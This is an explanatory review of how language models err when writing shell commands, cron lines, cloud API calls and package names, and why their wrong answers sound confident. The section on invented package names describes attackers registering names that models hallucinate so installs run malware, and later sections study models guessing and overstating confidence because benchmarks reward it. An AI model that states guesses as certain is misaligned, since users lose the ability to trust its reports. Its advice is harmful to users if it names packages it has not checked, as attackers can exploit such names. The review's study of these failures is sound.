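1. It runs `bash -n`, which reads a command without carrying it out and reports broken syntax, such as a missing quotation mark.
2. It runs `which` to see whether the program is installed.
3. It compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual page.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and existence | 50.0% | 0.0% |
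| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first row follows from the design of the benchmark. Althoubi used `bash -n` and `which` to confirm that the commands in two of the four groups were invalid. The checker uses the same two programs, so it was certain to catch those commands, which make up half the errors. It was almost certain to miss the other two groups, because a command with an invented option is normally well formed and names a real program. It raised no false alarms because every valid command in the benchmark had correct syntax and named an installed program.

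The option check caught 91.6% of the invalid options. It missed some because it lets a command through when it can't extract any options from the help text. It also produced all 198 false alarms, each caused by a real option missing from the extracted list. Better extraction would fix many of these, but some options are missing from the documentation itself. According to GNU's manual, `sed` accepted `-E` as an undocumented option for years.

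The ambiguous options are those with one hyphen and several letters. In `grep -rn`, the letters are two short options written together, while other programs treat such a group as one option. Abstaining on this form removed 59 of the 198 false alarms. It caused no additional missed errors in the benchmark, but only because none of the invented options had that form. Models do produce such options. Li and colleagues give the example of `msfvenom -list-formats`, where the correct command was `msfvenom -list formats`. A checker that abstained would miss this error.

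No model wrote any of the invalid commands, so the study measures how well the checker works on artificial errors. It does not measure how often models make errors or which kinds they make. Althoubi also tested the checker on 42 commands from a Claude model, but all were valid, so this could only test for false alarms.

The share of errors the checks catch depends heavily on the mix of errors. If a model's only mistakes were invented options, the first two checks would catch none of them, and the third would catch 91.6% at the benchmark's rates.

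The reliability of a warning also depends on the share of commands that are valid. In the benchmark, four commands in five are invalid, so nearly all the warnings are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 commands and only 50 are invalid. At the benchmark's rates, the abstaining checker would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 67 of the 950 valid ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Althoubi's proposed arrangement allows for this by letting the first two checks block a command while the option check only issues a warning. An agent could respond by reading the manual, which takes little effort. The option check typically takes under three milliseconds once the checker has stored a program's options.

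### Extracting an archive without `z`

The introduction to Althoubi's paper itself contains a narrow technical error. It gives `tar -xf archive.tgz` as a command that fails with an error message because it lacks `z`, the option for gzip compression. The command works in GNU tar, the usual version on Linux. GNU's *Using Less Space through Compression* explains that users don't need to specify the compression when reading an archive, because `tar` recognizes it from a signature at the start of the file. If that fails, `tar` uses the file's name.

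The exceptions are archives read from a pipe or certain tape drives. `cat archive.tar.gz | tar tf -` stops with an error message that includes the instruction to add `-z`.

The claim was true of GNU tar until version 1.15, released in December 2004, and may still be true of other implementations. The paper doesn't name an implementation. The example doesn't affect the results, but it shows how an outdated fact can last. Adding `z` to a command for a gzip archive still works, so people who learned the old rule have no reason to notice that it changed. A model could repeat the rule for the same reason, and the user would get a working command with a wrong explanation.

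### When the name is right and the meaning is wrong

Althoubi's three checks test whether a command can run, but not whether it will do what the user wanted. The same gap explains why, in the study's experiment on code edits, edits located by line number silently corrupted almost every file whose lines had shifted. Locating edits by function name was safer, but 12.7% of those edits changed the wrong function even in files that hadn't shifted, because two functions had the same name.

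An option can have the same problem, since two versions of a program can give one name different meanings. Suppose a user wants to set the port number in a file called `server.conf`, which contains the line `port=3000`, and a model answers:

`sed -i -E 's/port=[0-9]+/port=8080/' server.conf`

(This example is constructed, and the FreeBSD result below is inferred from the manuals, not tested.) In GNU `sed`, `-i` edits the file directly, and `-E` turns on extended patterns, in which `[0-9]+` means one or more digits. The line becomes `port=8080`, as the user wanted.

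In FreeBSD's version, `-i` must be followed by an extension for a backup copy, according to FreeBSD's *SED(1)*. The command therefore runs as follows:

1. `sed` takes the next word, `-E`, as the backup extension.
2. Extended patterns stay off, so the plus sign is an ordinary character.
3. `sed` looks for `port=`, one digit and a literal plus sign, and finds no match.
4. It saves a backup called `server.conf-E`, leaves the text as it was and reports success.

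The server keeps using port 3000, and the only clue is an oddly named extra file. The command would pass all three of Althoubi's checks, because its syntax is valid, `sed` is installed and the manual lists both options. To catch the error, a checker would need a rule that `-i` takes a value in this version of `sed`. It could then warn about an extension that looks like an option.

The more common form of the mistake is easier to notice. Under the FreeBSD rule, `sed -i 's/mkyong/google/g' testing.txt` makes `sed` take the editing instruction as the extension and the file name as the instruction. In *sed command hits “undefined label” error on Mac OS X*, mkyong reports the result on a Mac, whose `sed` also requires an extension. The error message looks unrelated because `sed` reads `testing.txt` as an instruction to jump (`t`) to a label called `esting.txt`, which does not exist.

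Small changes to the options decide whether the port command works, fails with an error or silently does nothing:

| Options | GNU `sed` | FreeBSD `sed` |
|---|---|---|
| `-i -E` | Changes the port | Changes nothing, leaves `server.conf-E` |
| `-Ei` | Changes the port | Error |
| `-iE` | Changes nothing, leaves `server.confE` | Changes nothing, leaves `server.confE` |
| `-i.bak -E` | Changes the port, keeps `server.conf.bak` | Changes the port, keeps `server.conf.bak` |

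Swapping two letters can therefore cause a silent failure even within GNU `sed`. GNU's manual also warns about `sed -ni 's/foo/bar/' FILE`, which combines two real options and leaves the file empty. The `-i` option replaces the file's contents with the lines `sed` prints, and `-n` stops `sed` from printing them.

FreeBSD's `sed` handles `-i` differently from both GNU and the other BSD systems, although people often describe the difference as one between GNU and BSD. Maste, a FreeBSD developer, points out in *Rationalizing sed -i/-I (in-place editing) argument handling* (2021) that the other BSD systems follow the same rule as GNU, and proposes moving FreeBSD to that rule in five stages because a sudden change would break existing scripts. The manual for FreeBSD 15.1, dated June 2025, still describes the extension as required. A model would therefore be wrong to say that BSD `sed` needs an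 extension, since OpenBSD and NetBSD don't require one, or that FreeBSD has already completed the change.

Writing the extension directly after `-i`, as in `-i.bak`, avoids the problem. According to Maste, this works on FreeBSD, OpenBSD, NetBSD, macOS and GNU. With a space, `-i .bak` works only on FreeBSD and macOS, and the others report `.bak` as an invalid instruction.

The backup also makes the result easy to check, because `diff server.conf.bak server.conf` prints every line that changed. If it prints nothing, the edit didn't change the file, even if `sed` reported no error.

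## Cloud library calls: how rarity predicts error

A *library* is ready-made code that other programs can use, and a *library call* is a line that runs one of its functions. Like a command with options, a call needs an exact name and accepts only certain arguments. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud libraries contain thousands of calls. Some appear in many published programs and others in almost none, so they are a good test of whether models make more mistakes on facts that are rare in their training text.

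Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. Each of its 622 tasks gives the model the beginning of a Python program, which loads the library, sets up a connection and ends with a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group". (IAM is the AWS service that manages users and permissions.) The model has to write the next call, in this case `add_user_to_group`.

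Jain and colleagues measured rarity by counting how often each call's name occurs in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They labeled a call rare if its name occurred at most 10 times, medium if it occurred 11 to 100 times, and common if it occurred more often. The count only estimates how often a name occurs in GPT-4o's training data, because OpenAI doesn't publish that data.

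### Binding a call to a stub

Running the models' calls on real cloud accounts would be slow and could delete something. Jain and colleagues used a *stub* for each call instead, an empty function that takes the documented arguments and does nothing. The test works like this:

1. A program builds the stub from the documentation and notes which arguments are required and which are optional.
2. It tries to *bind* the model's call to the stub, which means matching the arguments one by one.
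3. The call is valid if no required argument is missing and no unknown one is left over.

Google's CodeGemma-7B failed this test on `complete_lifecycle_action`, a common AWS call. Its answer included the correct argument `LifecycleHookName` but used `LifecycleHookToken` instead of `LifecycleActionToken`, so the call doesn't bind.

The test checks the names of the arguments but not their values. A call that deletes the wrong file would still count as valid, so the scores probably overstate how many calls would do what the user wanted.

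### A strong model on rare calls

The table sets the share of valid calls beside each model's score on HumanEval, a general coding test of 164 short Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval | Common calls | Medium calls | Rare calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.20% | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.45% | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 45.83% | 88.78% | 52.00% | 13.48% |
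| StarCoder2-15B | 44.15% | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.44% | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

GPT-4o's HumanEval score is close to its score on common cloud calls and more than 50 points above its score on rare ones. A model's HumanEval score is a poor guide to how well it handles rare calls. GPT-4o beats DeepSeekCoder-33B by 38 points on HumanEval but by less than 4 on rare calls. StarCoder2-15B and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B score nearly the same on HumanEval, yet StarCoder2-15B gets almost twice as many rare calls right.

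Rare calls might simply be harder to write. Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing calls with a similar spread of required arguments in each group. But rare calls also tend to be newer. The rare group includes some that never occur in the collection, so some of GPT-4o's failures may involve calls that Amazon or Microsoft released after its training data ended.

A company's private code is the extreme case, since a public model has normally never seen it. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared 100 calls to outside libraries with 100 calls specific to an internal Huawei project. On average, four small open models invented 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the internal ones.

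### How the rare calls failed

GPT-4o got 164 of the 267 rare calls wrong. (The counts here follow from the published percentages.)

| Mistake | Calls | Likely result when the line runs |
|---|---|---|
| The call doesn't exist | 87 | Error |
| Right call, wrong arguments | 55 | Error |
| A different call that exists | 22 | Error, or the wrong action |

The invented names often look reasonable. For a comment about getting the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment", CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, but the real call is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model seems to have built the name from the words of the comment. That method would have worked for `add_user_to_group`, so a model can get some rare calls right without having seen them if the library names its calls predictably.

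Most of these mistakes cause a visible error, but it may come late. Python looks up a call's name only when it runs that line. If an invented call is in code that runs only after a failed deployment, the program could work for months and then stop during an emergency.

Checking each call's name against the library's own list would catch the 87 invented calls before then. In Python, `hasattr(client, "get_latest_upgrade_details")` returns `False` if the connection object `client` has no such call. Checking the arguments as well would catch the 55 calls that misuse them.

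Neither check would reliably catch the other 22. In one task that required `get_deployed_application_health`, CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_application_health`, which also exists. If the arguments fit, the program would run and report on the wrong thing.

### Supplying the documentation

One remedy is to give the model the documentation. Jain and colleagues did this in two rounds. The model wrote a first attempt at the call, a search program used that attempt to find documentation, and the model, given that documentation, wrote the call again.

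They first tried this with StarCoder2-3B and a search that always found the right entry, to see which parts of the documentation help.

| Added to the request | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name of the call | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and short description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

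The list of arguments made most of the difference. The full documentation was about 13 times as long and added only two more points.

Real searches sometimes return the wrong page. When Jain and colleagues set the search to find the right entry only half the time, StarCoder2-3B's score on rare calls still rose from 11.61% to 46.07%. On common calls, which the model mostly got right without the search, its score fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. The search had to find the right entry more than 80% of the time to avoid lowering the score on common calls.

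GPT-4o lost even more on common calls. With the half-right search, it scored close to 50% on common, medium and rare calls, about what it would score if it always used whichever call the documentation described.

| GPT-4o, with a search that is right half the time | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Always look it up | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
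| Look it up only when in doubt | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

In the last row, a program searches for documentation only if the call in the model's first attempt is missing from an index of real calls or the model's confidence is low. Confidence counts as low if the model gave any token in the call's name a probability under 0.8. With these rules, GPT-4o received documentation for about 3% of common calls and 51% of rare ones.

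The confidence rule is needed because checking the index alone misses too many errors. A call can be in the index and still be the wrong one, or have the wrong arguments. In a separate test with StarCoder2-3B, searching only for calls missing from the index protected the common calls but raised rare ones to only 35.96%, ten points less than searching every time.

Even the right documentation doesn't guarantee a working call. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 library calls that were new, changed or withdrawn. When the models received only a short note about the change, 42.55% of the code ran, compared with 66.36% when they received the full documentation. Both figures exclude code that ignored the update, so the share of all answers that worked was lower. Prompts that made the models reason first or review their own code raised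 the share that ran by about 11 points. The models were mostly small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may well follow documentation better.

### Changed calls and newer models

Tests of newer models mostly cover calls that have changed, a related problem. When a library renames an argument, the old name may remain in years of published code while the new one is still rare.

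*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared *stable* calls, which stayed the same in every version, with *evolving* calls, which a later version added, changed or removed.

| Model | Stable calls | Evolving calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
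| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

These scores average several kinds of question, and the gap is wider on some. When GPT-5.5 had to list the arguments of SciPy calls from memory, it scored 99.0 on stable calls and 80.1 on evolving ones.

The models had no tools and no chance to reason before answering. When Cipollone and colleagues let three of them reason at length about PyTorch, the scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving calls still widened in newer versions of the library. A coding agent that can read the installed library should do better if it checks the call there, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that nothing prompts a model to check when it hasn't learned that the call has changed.

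Telling the models which version of the library the program used didn't measurably change their scores. The version number did affect their output, but they had too little information about the versions to use it. Describing what the missing call should do raised scores by 10 to 20 points.

Libraries that change faster cause more errors. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 Python files in which models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek, used frameworks such as LangChain. Programmers use these frameworks to build software around language models, and the frameworks' developers reorganize them often. In 84 files, at least one line that loads a library was wrong, missing or unnecessary. The most common fault, 93 of 228 cases, was trying to load a real component from the wrong location. Only 28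 cases involved something that had never existed.

GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake in a program of about 60 lines. It tried to import a PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but the reader is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. This failure comes early because imports are usually at the top of the file.

Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that looks up the current documentation, writes the code and tests it. Across five models, including GPT-5, it removed between 38.1% and 54.6% of the errors, leaving about half.

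Outdated knowledge doesn't explain every wrong name. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) examined GPT-4o's mistakes in Terraform, a language for describing cloud resources such as servers and databases. Apparently, 94.8% of the arguments that Terraform rejected as unsupported had never existed in any version, nor had any of the 44 unsupported resource types.

The newest models in these tests date from the spring of 2026 and already have successors. On popular libraries, the best of them are much more reliable than GPT-4o was on rare cloud calls, but the tests differ too much to show how far models have improved on rare calls. Rerunning CloudAPIBench on newer models would measure that directly.

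### Invented package names

A *package* is a library that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models invent package names as well as calls. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models by having them write 576,000 code samples and checking the packages they recommended. Of 2.23 million package references, 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

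Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails with an error. But anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models often invent. The install then succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Models repeat invented names often enough for this to work. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts.

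Checking the registry catches an invented package name only until someone registers it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can also add convincing documentation. An index of AWS calls doesn't have this weakness, because only Amazon can add calls to it. For packages, it is safer to copy the install command from the website of a project the user already trusts.

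Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of their package references. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading ones. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from the code and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed.

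All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. Such attacks still seem uncommon. About 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) were registered within roughly six months. At least one of the new packages carried malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

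Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name in the code can differ from the package's name. For example, programs import the `scikit-image` package as `skimage`.

The same difference can mislead a model that writes an install command. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and an automatic check flagged 179 of 823 package names. Half of these didn't exist, and the rest, including `skimage`, existed but had suspicious details. A command to install one of the existing packages runs without an error, even if the package isn't the one the user needs.

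Small models remain much worse than the leading ones. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant information from a search cut the rate to 11.5%.

The link between rarity and error also appears in package names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that names occurring in hundreds of the generated programs were never made up, and that most of the names newer models invented appeared only once.

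### Does rarity explain the cron errors?

Evidence from outside programming is mixed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote academic papers and found fewer invented authors for papers with more citations. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no link between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it (correlation −0.04). But that study counted how often the concept appeared in the test data, which may be a poor measure of how often it appears in training text.

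Errors may depend on how rarely a model has seen the particular fact, rather than the general topic. That could explain why models still get cron wrong even though people have written about it for decades. Judging by the weekday examples in the manuals, a model will often have seen `1-5` with cron's meaning but rarely with Quartz's. Warnings against using `#` in Debian's cron are probably rare too.

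This is an inference, because none of the cron tests covered here recorded how often each dialect appears in training text. Claude Sonnet 4 got every day-of-week request in CronGen right in ordinary cron, which fits the idea, but that benchmark didn't test Quartz.

Cipollone and colleagues saw something similar with library versions. When models had not learned the right call for a version, they tended to use frequent calls that exist in most versions instead. That resembles writing `1-5` for Quartz. Cipollone and colleagues mention SQL dialects as a related problem they did not test, and cron dialects are the same kind of problem.

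Rarity could explain both the cloud errors and the cron errors, although the cloud errors are mostly visible and the cron errors are often silent. Python rejects a made-up call, as most programs reject a made-up option, but Quartz accepts `1-5` without an error message.

Rarity can't explain all the cron errors. Some, such as `0 9 1-7 * 1` for the first Monday and `*/7` for "every 7 days", are common human mistakes. A model may have seen them more often than the corrections, so more text of the same kind would not help.

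Naming the library version didn't help in *LibEvoBench*, which is a reason to expect less from the advice to name the scheduler than Dan W's experience with Rovo suggests. But pages about Quartz usually include the word "Quartz" near the examples, while most Python code doesn't specify which version of NumPy it needs. Naming the scheduler may therefore work better than naming a version.

Judging by the documentation experiments, giving the model the manual page for the installed scheduler should help more than giving it only the scheduler's name. A model given the wrong page, such as Quartz's tutorial for a job that will run on Debian, may follow it, just as GPT-4o seems to have followed the wrong entries about cloud calls.

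Researchers could test the effect of rarity directly by counting the cron expressions for each scheduler in The Stack v2, then asking models for the same schedules in each dialect. If rarity matters, models should make more mistakes in the rarer dialects, even when the request names the scheduler.

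## Why a wrong answer sounds as sure as a right one

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports three different answers, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

A model that gives three different dates for one birthday probably assigned no date a high probability. The replies don't show this, because the software prints a token the same way whether its probability was 30% or 99%. The user sees doubt only if the model puts it into words, which it does only if training has made those words likely. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining and benchmarks both make models less likely to express doubt.

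### Birthdays that appear only once

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid:

1. Half of the judging test consists of valid answers. The other half consists of wrong ones, drawn at random from *E* plausible wrong answers.
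2. The model acts as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/*E*.
3. Each wrong answer makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test. If the model accepts one, it would also write that answer with a probability above 1/*E*, so the mistake weighs at least twice as much in writing as in judging.

A similar step covers the valid answers that the model rejects. If *V* is the number of valid answers, the result is:

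error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and how often those answers appear in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, just scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would imitate its training text very poorly.

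Birthdays are *arbitrary facts*, meaning that no pattern in the other data helps to predict them. For such facts Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them whose question appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will belong to people not mentioned in the text, and the model can only guess those.

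Kalai and colleagues simplify this to a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Assuming 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the full formula gives a lower bound of about 18% with 100 million training examples and under 8% with one million.

The bound applies only to *base models*, which have had no training after pretraining. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its plain-language account of the research, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain.

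Cron fits this theory only in part. Whether a scheduler numbers Sunday 0 or 1 is nearly arbitrary, and text about a rare scheduler may state it only once. But if Thursday and Friday are the only plausible meanings of 5, there is only one wrong answer. The term 2/*E* then equals 2, so the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. A separate theorem covers questions with few options, but it depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, not on how often a fact appeared.

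The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, but for decades people have wrongly published `0 9 1-7 * 1` as a schedule for the first Monday of the month. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the error rate, but their formulas don't include this effect. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the training text came from. By that definition, a model that repeats a common but faulty cron line isn't hallucinating.

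Kalai and colleagues concede that their definition of an error leaves out cases that depend on context missing from the prompt, and this gap matters more for cron than the previous one. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes cellphones. The same problem arises when a user asks for "a cron line" without mentioning that it will go into Quartz.

### Sixty percent sure that # is valid

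Developers train a base model further and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the user's scheduler accepts `#`. On a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, answering `0 9 * * 1#1` scores 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Answering would still score higher on average if the model were only 1% sure, because a wrong answer loses no points.

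Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating that rule in the question. The threshold *t* is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and abstaining, which scores 0, is better. At exactly 75% confidence, the two options score the same on average.

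| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 text of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would put the threshold at two thirds. The version that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 has 3.)

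Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. CronGen also gave no credit for it, since it accepted only a cron line as an answer, even for impossible schedules. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

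Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
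|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who used it would get a lower score on a benchmark that counts only right answers. When the questions stated a 1-point penalty, the check raised all four models' scores.

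This check would probably have stopped the birthday answers, since no two of them agreed, but it can't stop an error that a model makes every time. Spracklen and colleagues found that models repeated many of their invented package names every time. A model whose training data mostly pairs `1-5` with the word "weekday" may write it for Quartz just as consistently.

### Stating the penalty

If scoring causes the guessing, changing what training rewards should reduce it, and there is some evidence that it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

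Stating the rule in the question is less dependable. The four large models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Small models respond even less to changes in the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

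These models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them a candidate answer, telling them it was, say, 70% likely to be correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give that answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

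The jump to 91% was hardly an improvement. When Moon made the models answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so by abstaining on nearly all of them they missed many right answers. With a small model, offering a specific alternative to answering, such as "or reply that this scheduler can't do it", may change the answer much more than "only answer if you are 90% sure". It may also lead the model to refuse schedules that are possible.

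Benchmarks are a better explanation for why models attempt an answer than for why the answer sounds sure. A program that grades only the cron line would give `0 9 * * 1#1` the same point with or without a warning to check the manual. The tone probably comes more from the part of training in which people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance.

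OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 fit this explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after further training. The probabilities can still be useful. Jain and colleagues used low token probabilities to decide when GPT-4o should look up a cloud API call. But most people who ask for a cron line see only the text, without the probabilities.

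### Asking a model how sure it is

A user can ask a model for a confidence figure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such figures can be trusted, using 11 models and six sets of questions. The researchers published their plan before the study, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, was new. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death. The model then states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability, so Michael and colleagues could make the question harder or easier by changing only the margin.

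| Questions | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 88% | 79% |
| LifeEval, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, and people show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues attribute this to difficulty affecting accuracy more than it affects confidence, so confidence doesn't fall enough when a task gets harder or rise enough when it gets easier.

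Five of the models were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, their average stated confidence was 53.5%, close to their score of 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the overall gap of nine points probably overstates their overconfidence.

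In another set of questions, Michael and colleagues gave the models answers to rate, about half of them deliberately false. The models were overconfident here too, which bears on the habit of pasting an answer back and asking whether it is correct.

(In 54 cases a model hedged with words such as "maybe". Michael and colleagues had no rule for scoring those replies and left them out, so this study of confidence also had no place for an "I'm not sure".)

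Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study by Trent Cash and colleagues. People and four chatbots estimated their overall scores, rather than their accuracy on single answers, before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches. Both groups' initial estimates were too high. After the tasks, the people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots did not.

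Google's Gemini was the worst case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Cash and colleagues collected the data over two years, so this was an early Gemini, and it was unusually bad at the task. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as the people did.

Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author of the study, said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with well-calibrated confidence. The study deliberately used questions that a search can't settle. Most cron questions are more like the London question because a manual can answer them, but that helps only if the model opens it.

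### A hard question that looks easy

In LifeEval, guessing an age of death to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20, and the models' confidence fell for the narrower range, though not far enough. A request for a Quartz schedule gives no such sign of difficulty, because "every weekday at nine" has the same words and needs an equally short answer whether it is for a crontab or for Quartz.

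If a model's confidence depends mostly on how familiar a question looks, it should be nearly as high for Quartz as for a crontab, even though the model is less accurate on Quartz. This is an inference, since none of the studies of confidence covered here tested cron questions. A reasoning model that works out which scheduler will read the line before answering could behave quite differently.

A simple test would be to ask a model for the same hundred schedules in POSIX cron, Quartz and Spring, with a confidence figure for each answer, and check whether the jobs would run on the intended days. If accuracy fell from one dialect to another while confidence stayed the same, the model's stated confidence would be little use for telling which dialects it gets wrong more often.

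### What developers ask of their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to hold back when unsure. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, Kalai and colleagues report. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the aims of the company's honesty tests, including not guessing when confidence is low. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.)

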